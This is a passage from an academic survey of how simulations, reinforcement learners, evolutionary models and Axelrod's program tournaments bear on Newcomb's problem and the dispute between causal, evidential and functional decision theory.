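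Both professors seem absurd, but Elga argues that they face the same decision problem in different settings, and hardly any decision theorist holds a view that condemns both. A simulation would not give a reason to condemn both either. People who behave like Causey get more shocks than people who leave the outlets alone, while the visitors of people who behave like Evidentia get fewer shocks than the visitors of people who hold back. Anyone who judges Causey by these results has to approve of Evidentia. Elga concludes that our intuitions are wrong about at least one of the cases, and that a full defence of either theory must explain why.

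### Greene's experiments

Greene treats the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers as a question about experimental design. An experimenter varies one thing, the independent variable, and measures its effect on another, the dependent variable. In a drug trial, these might be the drug and the patient's recovery. In decision theory, the dependent variable is how much value the agent obtains, usually measured by her own preferences. The independent variable could be the act she performs or the decision theory she uses, and Greene argues that the two sides disagree about which of these to vary.

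These are thought experiments, and Greene deduces their results from the description of the problem. There is an obstacle, however. A decision problem describes what an agent believes, while her earnings depend on what the world is like. In Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, and nothing follows from that about what anyone will actually earn. Greene's solution is to build an "experimental resolution" of the problem:

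1. Describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs.
2. Specify a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, so that her probabilities match the real chances. For an idealised agent, also remove any limits on thinking time and ability.
3. Work out the average results in that situation for different acts or different decision theories.

For Newcomb's problem, step 2 supplies a predictor who is as reliable as the agent believes. If the experimenter varies the act and holds everything else fixed, taking both boxes adds $1,000. To vary the decision theory, the experimenter gives the agent a theory before the predictor examines her. Agents whose theory recommends one box then usually get $1 million, and agents whose theory recommends both usually get $1,000.

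A programmer can run either experiment with the same code. She varies acts by overriding the agent's choice after the program has filled the boxes, and varies theories by swapping one agent for another before the program calls the predictor. She can also just record what agents choose and earn, without intervening. Greene recognises that this third experiment suits EDT, since it measures a correlation rather than an effect. The three designs give different results across a few problems.

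| Problem | Record acts, among agents with the same evidence | Set the act | Set the decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | box B only | both boxes | box B only |
| Transparent Newcomb | both boxes | both boxes | box B only |
| Smoking lesion | abstain (smoke, on the tickle defence) | smoke | smoke |

In the smoking lesion problem, Susan believes that neither her choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. The experimental resolution must make that belief true, so a separate process gives the lesion to some of the population. Changing Susan's act or her theory then changes only how much she enjoys smoking. Greene concludes that abstaining is irrational, and presents this as a result about what abstaining achieves, without appealing to a verdict about the case.

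Scoring decision theories is most controversial in Transparent Newcomb. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz observes that an agent does better by taking both boxes, whether it sees a million or an empty box. FDT agents, who take one box, do better only if the comparison also counts their greater chance of finding a full box. Schwarz accepts that this would interest an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but he still thinks that leaving the $1,000 behind is "insane".

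Greene's main reason for scoring theories is that it seems odd for rationality to hold people back. If two agents have the same goals, abilities and accurate beliefs, and luck averages out, we might expect the more rational one to do better. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives the counterexample of someone who pays people for sincerely believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument. The payment wouldn't make the argument any better. Greene's method excludes problems that reward agents for using a particular theory, but it includes Newcomb's problem because the predictor rewards a predicted act.

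Scoring theories also has a practical advantage when agents have limited time and computing power, as software agents always do. An act has the same consequences however the agent arrived at it, so scoring acts doesn't show which method of choosing is worth using under those limits. An experimenter who scores theories can give each one the same problems, computing power and deadline, then compare their average results.

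A problem devised by Ahmed shows another advantage of scoring decision theories. An agent must travel to one of two cities, and Death, who predicts very well, waits in the city where he expects her to go. For $1 she can let an unpredictable coin decide. About half the people who pay survive, while nearly everyone else dies, so scoring decision theories favours a theory that recommends paying. Scoring acts is harder, because the agent's estimate of where Death is waiting shifts as she leans towards one city, so it isn't clear which situation step 2 should describe. Also, once the coin has sent her to a city, going there has the same effects as going there without the coin, apart from the lost dollar.

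Greene's method still relies on intuitions, because someone has to decide whether to measure effects or correlations. Greene names two obstacles to measuring correlations. One is the intuition that rational choice concerns what our choices cause. The other is the worry that this approach would imply that Susan should not smoke, which troubles only people who already think she should.

### When the experiment starts

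An experiment on decision theories must begin early enough to capture all of a theory's effects. Greene says it should start when the agent can first adopt a theory. But if the predictor made the prediction before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can change it, so by Greene's rule a theory that recommends taking both boxes should come out $1,000 ahead. The experimenter could instead vary whatever produced the agent, which would put one-boxing ahead again. Greene says this tests an "agent generator", not the agent's own rationality.

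The same reasoning applies to Neal's predictor, which sorts people into categories. If it uses only birthplace and height, adopting a new decision theory does not change the prediction, and Greene's test favours taking both boxes. FDT can differ from Greene's test when the prediction came before the agent existed. If the predictor had modelled the decision procedure the agent would later run, FDT would recommend taking one box regardless of when the prediction was made.

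It is hard to say when an agent in a simulation adopts a theory, because a programmer usually writes the theory into it. This makes the programmer part of the generator. If the predictor reads the finished code, both descriptions of the experiment give the same result. The results differ if the predictor reads only the programmer's earlier design notes, because changing the agent's code then does not change the prediction, while changing the programmer's habits would change both the code and the prediction.

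Similar timing problems affect the theories that Greene examines. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to plans she made earlier, but if nobody warned her about the prediction, she had no chance to plan and takes both boxes. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory recommends following the strategy she would have chosen with her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. Greene imagines a prediction made at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent without evidence can't tell whether that moment has passed. If she thinks there is less than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it is still to come, the causal version of Meacham's theory recommends taking both boxes. Greene finds none of the existing theories entirely satisfactory and suggests that FDT might avoid this problem.

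With more than one agent, the experimenter must also decide how many to change at once. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, replacing two CDT agents with two FDT agents raises each player's earnings from $1,000 to $1,000,000. Replacing only one leaves the new agent with nothing instead of $1,000, because the remaining CDT agent still defects. The first change favours FDT and the second favours CDT, but after the second the players are no longer twins.

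An agent's kind depends on its preferences as well as its decision theory. Schwarz describes twins who each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own. The total is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise, so silence is never worse than confessing and may be better. Two CDT agents with these preferences can stay silent and serve one year each. Schwarz says a successful agent for a world like ours would be a CDT agent who cares about others. A simulation in which all the CDT agents are selfish therefore tests CDT together with selfishness.

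### Readings of "better"

The online essay *Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things people could mean when they call one decision theory better than another. Two of them differ only in whether an agent's acts fit the theory or the agent applies it, and they share a row in the table.

| What "better" could mean | Theory favoured |
|---|---|
| A miracle overrides the agent's nature at the moment of choice, and the act that the theory recommends has better results | CDT |
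| Real agents who more often choose what the theory recommends do better | EDT |
| Real agents who adopt the theory do better | depends on the problems |
| A miracle changes the agent's makeup when it is first fixed, so that she follows or applies the theory, and she does better | depends on the problems |
| Agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt the theory do better | depends on the problems |
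| Programmers who build a certain way of reasoning into their agents produce agents that do better | depends on the problems |
| Programmers who accept the theory produce agents that do better | depends on the problems |

In Newcomb's problem, the later readings favour one-boxing if the change happens before the prediction and affects it. Other problems could reverse the ranking, for example by punishing agents whose programmers accepted a certain theory. The essay concludes that there is probably no fact about which theory is best, and argues that nothing is left to debate once we have said exactly what we want from a theory.

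Caspar Oesterheld argues in the blog post *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that there is no agreed way to measure which decision theory does better, even on a single problem. He thinks choosing a metric is probably about as hard as choosing a theory, because plausible metrics are fairly easy to match to plausible theories.

The payoffs alone don't provide a metric. In the twins' game, Erica and Chloe agree about every payoff, and both can see that a million dollars is more than a thousand. They disagree about whether to compare people who open different boxes, and each one's answer is close to a restatement of her theory.

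A metric based on experience has the same problem. Oesterheld's *Doing what has worked well in the past* (2018) proves that an agent who learns to choose whatever has worked well before ends up following EDT. Such an agent ranks acts by the results that followed them, whether or not the acts caused those results, so the policy is less neutral than it sounds. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton and a co-author also point out that past success is a reason to trust a method only if whatever made it succeed is still present, which a record of success cannot establish by itself.

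Greene's work is the best evidence that Oesterheld's claim is too strong. Greene chose a metric, the average result of adopting a theory, and then found that no existing theory fully satisfied it. Greene could even use the metric to find faults in theories designed with similar aims. Different metrics can also agree. Smoking gives the better result whether an experimenter sets Susan's act or her decision theory, so people who disagree about Newcomb's problem can still accept that result.

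A practical purpose can also determine the metric. Someone writing a program that other programs will inspect before dealing with it has good reason to score whole designs, including the effects of being inspected. She can do this whether she thinks one-boxing is rational or, like Schwarz, thinks it is a mistake that sometimes leads to a better outcome.

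## Which choices do learning and selection lead to?

A programmer can let an agent's behaviour develop through learning or evolution instead of writing a decision theory into it. These processes don't always lead to the same choice in Newcomb's problem. Even with identical payoffs, some learning programs come to take one box and others come to take both. Which choice a program learns depends on what the predictor responds to, and on whether the program credits a payoff to a single act or to the whole policy behind it. A policy is the rule or set of probabilities from which an agent draws its acts, such as taking one box 80% of the time.

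### How a value-based learner works

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its choices through trial and error, using numerical rewards. A value-based learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward each act brings. After each act, it moves that act's estimate part of the way towards the reward received. If the estimate is 6, the reward is 10 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 6.4. In problems with several steps, the update also includes an estimate of later reward, but the simpler update above is enough for a single choice like Newcomb's problem.

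The learner also needs a way to turn its estimates into choices. An ε-greedy learner takes the act with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries something else. A softmax learner chooses each act with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the act's estimate and τ is called the temperature. If two acts have estimates of 5 and 10, it takes the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time at temperature 5 and over 99% of the time at temperature 1. Programmers usually lower ε or the temperature as training goes on, so that the learner explores early and later uses what it has found.

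The usual guarantees for these methods assume a Markov decision process, in which the reward and the next situation depend only on the current situation and the act. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study a more general model that they call a Newcomblike decision process. In this model, the reward and the next situation can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

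The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days will probably bring fewer accidents but slightly longer trips, so the car learns to be careful. Once many such cars are on the road and everyone knows they are careful, other drivers start cutting in front of them. The car's random trials measured the effect of driving carefully for a day, not the effect of being known to drive carefully.

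### The policy that the learner leaves

In their version of Newcomb's problem, Bell and colleagues use small payoffs.

| | Predictor guesses one box | Predictor guesses both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | 10 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 15 | 5 |

The predictor knows the agent's policy but not how its next random draw will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the predictor guesses one box with probability x. The average rewards are then:

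- taking one box: 10x
- taking both boxes: 15x + 5(1 − x) = 10x + 5
- following the policy: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10. But a value-based learner compares the two acts instead of using the last line, and taking both boxes earns 5 more whatever x is.

Suppose a softmax learner starts at x = 0.5 and its estimates keep up with its changing policy. It earns 7.5 per round at first. At temperature 5 it ends up taking one box 27% of the time and earning 6.3. At temperature 1 it ends up taking one box less than 1% of the time and earning barely more than 5. Its earnings fall with each adjustment, even though each one shifts probability to the act with the better average.

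This comparison is close to CDT's, since it applies the same chance of a full box to both acts. An EDT agent who knew x would do the same because, as the tickle defence describes, her act tells her nothing more about the guess once she knows her policy.

### Why learners can settle only on ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove that whenever a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it gives positive probability only to acts that are best given that the agent is following that policy. In this Newcomb problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes.

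The theorem has two conditions. First, in the long run the learner must almost always take acts with the highest estimates. Second, if its policy settles, its estimates must approach the true averages under that policy. The common updating rules meet the second condition if the learner keeps trying every act, its learning rates are suitable and the environment responds continuously to the policy.

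The proof assumes that the policy has settled. The environment then settles too, because it responds to the policy, so the learner samples from a fixed set of rewards and its estimates approach the true averages. If the learner were still taking an act that was worse than another, it would eventually estimate that act's average reward as lower and drop the act, which contradicts the assumption that the policy has settled. Because the learner explores, it also can't have abandoned an act that is better than the ones it still takes.

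Every continuous Newcomblike decision process has at least one ratifiable policy, and some have several. Bell and colleagues give a coordination game in which the opponent draws from the same policy as the agent. Each player gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* a third of the time are all ratifiable, though the last earns only 2/3 on average. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the best result even when the best policy is ratifiable.

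The loss can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another of their examples, both acts carry a penalty of 100(x − ½)², where x is the probability of the first act, and the first act yields an extra 1. The best policy takes the first act with probability 0.505 and yields about 0.5. Because the first act always yields 1 more than the second, the only ratifiable policy is to take it every time, which yields −24.

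If a learner does not keep exploring, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the acts it still takes must have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same act, such as always one-boxing, meets this weaker condition. A learner that has settled on one box and never tries both again will not find out that taking both would yield 15.

### Death in Damascus, and learners that never settle

Some problems, such as Death in Damascus, have no good policy that always takes the same act. Death in Damascus is like Ahmed's problem of Death and the two cities, but without the coin. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. In the version by Bell and colleagues, survival is worth 10, death is worth 0, and Death knows the traveller's policy but not the outcome of a random draw. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to pick each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy learner always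 favours one city heavily, so it cannot settle on this policy.

To test whether a softmax learner does better, they made the problem asymmetric by raising the value of meeting Death in Aleppo from 0 to 5. If the traveller goes to Aleppo with probability y, then Aleppo is worth 10 − 5y and Damascus is worth 10y. The two values are equal at y = 2/3, where the traveller earns about 6.7. This mixture, too, is the best policy and the only ratifiable one.

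In round n of each run, the temperature was n^(−α), so a larger α meant faster cooling. Bell and colleagues tried values of α at intervals of 0.025, with 20,000 runs of 5,000 rounds for each. They did 510,000 runs for each of a finer set of values between 0.5 and 0.55 to check that a kink in the success rate at 0.5 was real. A run succeeded if the learner's final estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5, a threshold that distinguishes learners that found the mixture from those stuck in Aleppo and earning 5. The learner reliably found the mixture as long as the cooling was slow enough. The best policy is also ratifiable here, so the runs do not show that such learners seek out the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, the best policy is not ratifiable, and the learner leaves it.

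Slow cooling does not always help. Bell and colleagues construct the Repellor Problem, which has three acts and only one ratifiable policy, an equal mixture of all three. When a softmax learner gets close to that mixture, the rewards tend to push it away. They prove that, under conditions that such learners can satisfy, the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

A more familiar game seems to have the same effect. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent picks each move with the same probability as the agent. An agent that always plays rock always draws and earns 0. That policy is not ratifiable, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns −3 on average, the lowest of any policy. In the plotted runs, five with softmax learners and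 five with ε-greedy learners, the learners kept changing their favourite move, and the ε-greedy learners stayed with each favourite for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither kind of learner ever settles.

A learner that never settles may still do well. Bell and colleagues also derive conditions on how often a learner can take each act in the long run, and in Newcomb's problem these conditions allow a learner to take one box nearly always. Consider an ε-greedy learner whose estimates are plain averages of past rewards. It has mostly taken one box, so its estimate for that act is about 10. When it tries both boxes while exploring, it gets 15, because the predictor still expects one-boxing. Enough of these rewards lift the estimate for two-boxing above 10, and the learner switches. The predictor responds to the new policy, so two-boxing now earns 5. The estimate soon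 falls below 10, and the learner goes back to one box. About one reward of 5 cancels each exploratory 15, so two-boxing becomes rare as exploration becomes rare.

The same learner could get stuck two-boxing. If it mostly two-boxes at first, the predictor forecasts that, and each exploratory attempt at one-boxing earns nothing. Early luck can therefore determine whether the learner earns about 10 or about 5, even with the same code and payoffs. The luckier learner benefits from pooling rounds it played under different policies, much as one-boxers came out ahead when Neal's two towns were pooled.

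### When the predictor follows the act

In a footnote, Bell and colleagues mention that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, a different predictor predicts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. They point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its reward depends only on the act, so the usual guarantees apply.

With the same payoffs and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6. The same value-based learner will now learn to take one box. If the predictor's accuracy is p, one-boxing earns 10p and two-boxing earns 15 − 10p, so one-boxing is better when p is above 0.75. Lewis's formula gives the same threshold, because the small prize is half the large one.

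Bell and colleagues think their own predictor is more realistic for software, because a program's source code can reveal the probability of each act even when the program uses pseudo-random numbers to choose one. This depends on whether the predictor also has those numbers, since running a copy of the program with them would reveal the act itself.

An earlier experiment used a fixed-accuracy predictor. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) imagined two underwater robots that cannot communicate and find two leaking oil wells. Each robot can repair a leak or leave it. The payoffs are losses.

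| | Partner repairs | Partner does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

They treated this as Newcomb's problem, with a prediction in place of the partner's choice. Repairing corresponds to taking one box. Adding 4,000 to each payoff and then dividing by 200 gives the payoffs that Bell and colleagues later used, so the two set-ups differ mainly in the predictor.

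Meyer and colleagues tested two ε-greedy learners, one that used a standard updating rule called SARSA and one that averaged its past payoffs. Each played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs at each level of predictor accuracy. The learners repaired when the predictor was very accurate but not when it was very inaccurate. Near an accuracy of 0.75, where the two acts are equally good, the SARSA learner chose roughly at random, while the averaging learner stayed closer to the choice with the higher expected value.

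Meyer and colleagues think CDT cannot handle Newcomb-like problems. Their simulation cannot support that view, because the act determines the chances of each payoff, and CDT also recommends repairing when the predictor is accurate. The experiment shows that standard learners find the act with the higher average payoff when the averages stay fixed, as we would expect from the theory of Markov decision processes.

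They also ran the prisoner's dilemma with two learning robots. Both learned not to repair when each received only its own payoff, but learned to repair when each received the sum of the two payoffs. The programmer changed the robots' goals but not how they chose, as with Schwarz's twins who care about each other.

### Giving credit to whole policies

A learner can also estimate the value of policies instead of acts. Suppose it faces the predictor of Bell and colleagues and has eleven candidate policies, which take one box with probability 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It plays each policy for a long stretch and records the average payoff. The average rises steadily from 5 to 10 as the probability of taking one box increases, so the learner settles on always taking one box.

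The theorem about ratifiable policies is consistent with Oesterheld's result that repeating whatever has worked well leads to EDT, because the learners differ in what they assign values to. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work, including Oesterheld's, the learner usually assigns values to the thing it chooses. Their own learners choose policies but assign values to acts. Under one fixed policy, the predictor's guess is just as likely to be "one box" whichever act the agent happens to draw, so a record of acts lacks the correlation with the guess that a record of policies contains.

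Scoring policies takes more computation than scoring acts. An agent with two possible acts in each of ten situations needs 20 estimates to score acts, but has 1,024 policies to compare even if it never randomises. This is one reason researchers care what value-based learners do in Newcomb-like environments, even though these learners can miss the best policy. Bell and colleagues add that methods for such learners are already well developed, and that most real environments probably respond only partly to an agent's policy.

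In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an infra-Bayesian agent, which rates each whole policy by its average result in the worst environment the agent considers possible. In their Newcomb problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing, the transparent box holds 1, and the predictor reads the agent's policy with an adjustable accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below, which is the best policy in each case. It also played optimally in Asymmetric Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

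The agent succeeds in the Newcomb test because it evaluates each policy together with the prediction that the policy brings about. An ordinary expected-value calculation over the same policies would give the same answer. The test does not involve learning, because the programmers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It also does not test the worst-case rule, because the agent has only one environment to consider.

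### Stable policies and optimal policies

Engineers have met the same problem in systems that retrain on their own data. A recommendation system changes what its users watch, and its next version is trained on what they watched. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a framework for reinforcement learning in which the policy in use changes both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next. A policy is "performatively stable" if it is the best response to the environment it creates, an idea that closely resembles ratifiability. A system that repeatedly retrains on data from its latest policy converges to a stable policy under certain smoothness conditions.

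Retraining goes wrong in Newcomb's problem if the engineers treat the chance that the opaque box is full as fixed. Suppose the current policy takes one box 80% of the time, so the opaque box is full 80% of the time. If that figure is held fixed, the best new policy is to take both boxes. Once the engineers install that policy, the opaque box is always empty. Taking both boxes is still the best response, so retraining stops at a policy that earns 5.

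Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a stable policy can be worse than the best one by a fixed amount, and that earlier work in the field aimed only for stability. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, compares the total value each earns in the environment it creates, and moves in the better direction. In the Newcomb problem above, a policy that takes one box 45% of the time earns 7.25 and one that does so 55% of the time earns 7.75, so a method like this would move towards one-boxing. Chen and Huang prove that their algorithm gets close to the best policy with a reasonable amount of computation. The proof requires the environment's response to the policy to be smooth, and to be weak relative to a bonus that the algorithm gives for randomising.

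When the environment responds abruptly to a change in policy, even stability is hard to reach, and a stable policy without randomisation may not exist. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) therefore lets the learner draw a new policy from a mixture at the start of each run. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would do better, on average, in the environments that the mixture's own policies create. Local stability requires only that small changes bring no improvement. Mandal proves that a simple learning rule brings a mixture as close as we like to local stability, however abruptly the environment responds. Global stability is not always possible. In one of Mandal's examples, whatever the mixture, some other policy does better by at least a fixed margin.

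A stable policy can earn less than an unstable one. In Newcomb's problem, always taking one box fails Mandal's stability test by 5, because two-boxing would earn 5 more in the environment that one-boxing creates. Always taking both boxes passes perfectly but earns half as much. An experimenter who reports only stability would therefore rank the lower-earning policy higher.

Changing an agent's beliefs about itself can have a similar effect to changing how it assigns credit. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that predict their own acts with the same model they use for the rest of the world. Such an agent can treat a choice it is considering as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it reasons as EDT recommends and cooperates with an exact twin in the prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues prove that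 these agents approach an equilibrium in which each responds well to its own beliefs, provided the possibilities they consider include the true description of the world with themselves in it. The agent that the paper uses to meet this condition considers every computable universe, which is far beyond any real program.

They contrast these agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, which they trace to the same "do more of what worked" rule that Oesterheld shows to produce EDT. These results are compatible because the choice the rule leads to depends on what is in the learner's record. When two separate learners explore independently, one player's defection is unrelated to the other's, so defection has the higher average payoff in their records. If the twins' random choices always matched, each would find that cooperation has the higher average payoff.

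### Selection among predictable agents

In evolution, an agent with a higher total payoff leaves more descendants, and they inherit whatever made it act as it did. Albert and Heiner (2001), in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, applied this idea to a population of predictors and a population of people whose choices they predict, with members of the two matched at random. Some of the people consider their own predictability when they calculate expected values, and they take one box. Others ignore it and take both. The predictors can observe which type they are facing.

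Albert and Heiner find that, given this predictability, evolution favours the people who take it into account. This could happen quickly. With the payoffs of Bell and colleagues, one-boxers get 10 and two-boxers get 5 if the predictors never misread a type. If each type also leaves offspring in proportion to its payoff, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation. One-boxers who start as 1% of the population would then be a majority after seven generations.

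Albert and Heiner also give a causal analysis, which shows that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation. The person's type influences both the prediction and the choice, and selection acts on the type. A defender of CDT can accept this analysis because the model doesn't imply that a person's choice affects a prediction already made.

The outcome depends heavily on the assumption that predictors can observe types. A mutant that looks like a one-boxer to the predictors but takes both boxes gets 15, more than anyone else, so its descendants spread until looking like a one-boxer no longer predicts one-boxing. A value-based learner discovers the same opportunity whenever it tries both boxes while its policy still favours taking one. Selection leads to stable one-boxing only if this mutation cannot occur, or if the predictors can detect it.

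### Who meets whom

Evolution can favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without any predictor, as long as similar agents tend to meet. Brian Skyrms, who also modelled deliberation as a loop, pointed out that biologists' formulas for fitness (the average number of descendants) match philosophers' formulas for expected value. Let A be the partner's type and B the agent's own:

- Random pairing: the sum over A of P(A) × the payoff of B against A
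- Correlated pairing: the sum over A of P(A | B) × the payoff of B against A

When agents meet at random, a cooperator and a defector face the same mix of partners, and the defector always does better. When agents tend to meet others of their own type, the probability of a cooperative partner depends on the agent's own type. Expected payoffs follow CDT's formula in the first case and EDT's in the second, with the partner in place of the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem.

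Suppose a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. Each agent meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. If c is the share of cooperators in the population, the average payoffs are:

- cooperator: 3r + 3(1 − r)c
- defector: 1 + 4(1 − r)c

When cooperators are very rare (c close to 0), they earn 3r and defectors earn 1, so cooperation spreads if r is greater than 1/3. When nearly everyone cooperates (c close to 1), cooperators earn 3 and a defector earns 5 − 4r, so cooperation resists invasion if r is greater than 1/2.

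| Probability r | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | everyone defects |
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | a stable mixture of both types |
| Above 1/2 | everyone cooperates |

At r = 0.4, for example, the population settles with one-third cooperators, and both types earn 1.8. Yet any single cooperator would have gained by defecting against the partner it actually met, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, or 1 instead of 0 against a defector. The correlation is between types, so changing one act in one meeting does not change the partner.

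Critics of this kind of evolutionary explanation have objected that its results depend heavily on the assumed correlation. The table supports this objection, since selection favours defection when r is 0.2 and cooperation when r is 0.6. Correlation can also be negative, meaning that agents tend to meet the other type, which helps defectors. But r is a fact about a population, and biologists can look for reasons why it might be high, such as relatives living near one another. A simulation is informative about a real population if someone has measured r there, but it cannot show which value is right for comparing decision theories.

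### What receives the credit

Comparing the Newcomb cases, with payoffs of 10, 0, 15 and 5 in every row, shows how much the design matters.

| What the predictor responds to | What the process scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy | single acts | both boxes, if the policy settles and exploration continues |
| The agent's policy | whole policies | one box |
| The act, with 90% accuracy | single acts | one box |
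| The agent's inherited type | types | one box |

The person who calculates the rewards can also determine the result. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, who wants the agent to obtain as much money as possible. The agent faces Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000 and a predictor that is right 90% of the time. If the overseer sees how much money the agent ended up with and bases the score on that, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does.

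An overseer who sees only the choice has to estimate the money. One who uses EDT will score one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000, while one who uses CDT will score two-boxing $1,000 higher than one-boxing. In either case the agent's act determines its score, so the agent will follow the overseer's theory whichever theory it uses itself. Oesterheld does not consider learning and assumes that the agent already understands its situation. But a value-based learner that received these scores would also learn to follow the overseer's theory, since each act would always bring the same reward.

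The first two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in how the learner keeps score. The learner that scores policies is better if the aim is to build a program that earns as much as possible from a predictor that reads policies, since it earns 10 per round and the other earns 5. A causal decision theorist can accept this and still point out that the higher-earning program forgoes 5 every round.

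## What did tournaments between submitted programs show?

In a tournament, people write the competing agents' strategies instead of leaving them to learning or selection. The political scientist Robert Axelrod published the results of the two best-known tournaments in 1980. Both used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier moves. The payoffs in each round were the same as in the previous section's evolutionary example. Two cooperators got 3 points each, and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing.

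The first tournament had 14 entries. The winner was Tit for Tat, a program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Axelrod then held a larger tournament with 63 entries, and Tit for Tat won again. He attributed its success to five properties: it was never the first to defect, it retaliated, it went back to cooperating when the opponent did, it did not try to outscore the opponent, and it was simple.

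Tit for Tat never gets more points than its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It wins tournaments by getting good totals from many matches. Matches in the second tournament lasted 151 rounds on average. In a match of that length, Tit for Tat and a program that always defects would score as follows:

| | Against Tit for Tat | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects |
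|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 453 | 453 | 150 |
| Always defect | 155 | 755 | 151 |

Suppose the field contains only these three types. Tit for Tat scores 298 points more than constant defection against each Tit for Tat player, but 302 points fewer against each unconditional cooperator. The ranking of the two programs therefore depends on their opponents, and constant defection scores more if the field has as many unconditional cooperators as Tit for Tat players.

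These tournaments do not distinguish CDT from EDT. A player who defects once against Tit for Tat and then goes back to cooperating scores 5 and then 0 over two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Because defecting now causes a loss in the next round, both CDT and EDT recommend cooperating with Tit for Tat except near the end of a match. But studies of Axelrod's tournaments do show how much a ranking depends on luck and on which programs entered.

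### Running the second tournament again

The code for Axelrod's first tournament is lost. The Fortran programs submitted to the second tournament survive online, but the final code that ran the matches does not. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) changed the old programs only as much as modern compilers required and connected them to Axelrod-Python, an open-source library for running such tournaments. Because they used the original programs, they did not have to guess at anyone's strategy from a written description.

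They had to guess the length of one match. Axelrod reported that each pair of programs played five matches, but listed only four lengths: 63, 77, 151 and 308 rounds. He gave the average as 151, so the missing length was probably 156.

Some entries use random numbers, so the results can vary between runs, but Axelrod's published ranking came from a single tournament. Knight and colleagues ran their tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat had the highest average score and won about 63% of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in the original, won about 31%, so it might have become the famous one if the random numbers had been different. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of cycles of retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checks whether the opponent seems random or mostly defects.

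Most of the other results held up. Forty of the 63 programs changed rank, usually by one to three places. Among the top programs, Danny Champion's fell the furthest, from second to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that it did not reset its count of the opponent's cooperative moves between matches. They corrected this, but nobody knows whether the error affected the original result.

The programs cooperated unusually often, 75% of the time on average. People already knew that Tit for Tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The field was also less varied than its size suggests. Axelrod had found that a program's scores against just five of the entrants predicted 98% of the variation in overall scores (96% in the reconstruction).

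Knight and colleagues then asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more entries. They took 209 strategies from the Python library and calculated the result of adding every combination of one, two, three or four of them, almost 79 million tournaments in all. Tit for Tat won about 85% of the tournaments with one addition, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. At least 63 of the programs in each tournament were still Axelrod's. In a blog post about the reconstruction, Knight concludes that the original field suited Tit for Tat particularly well and that "generalising from that tournament is a mistake", although the win rates look like evidence that Tit for Tat is a strong strategy.

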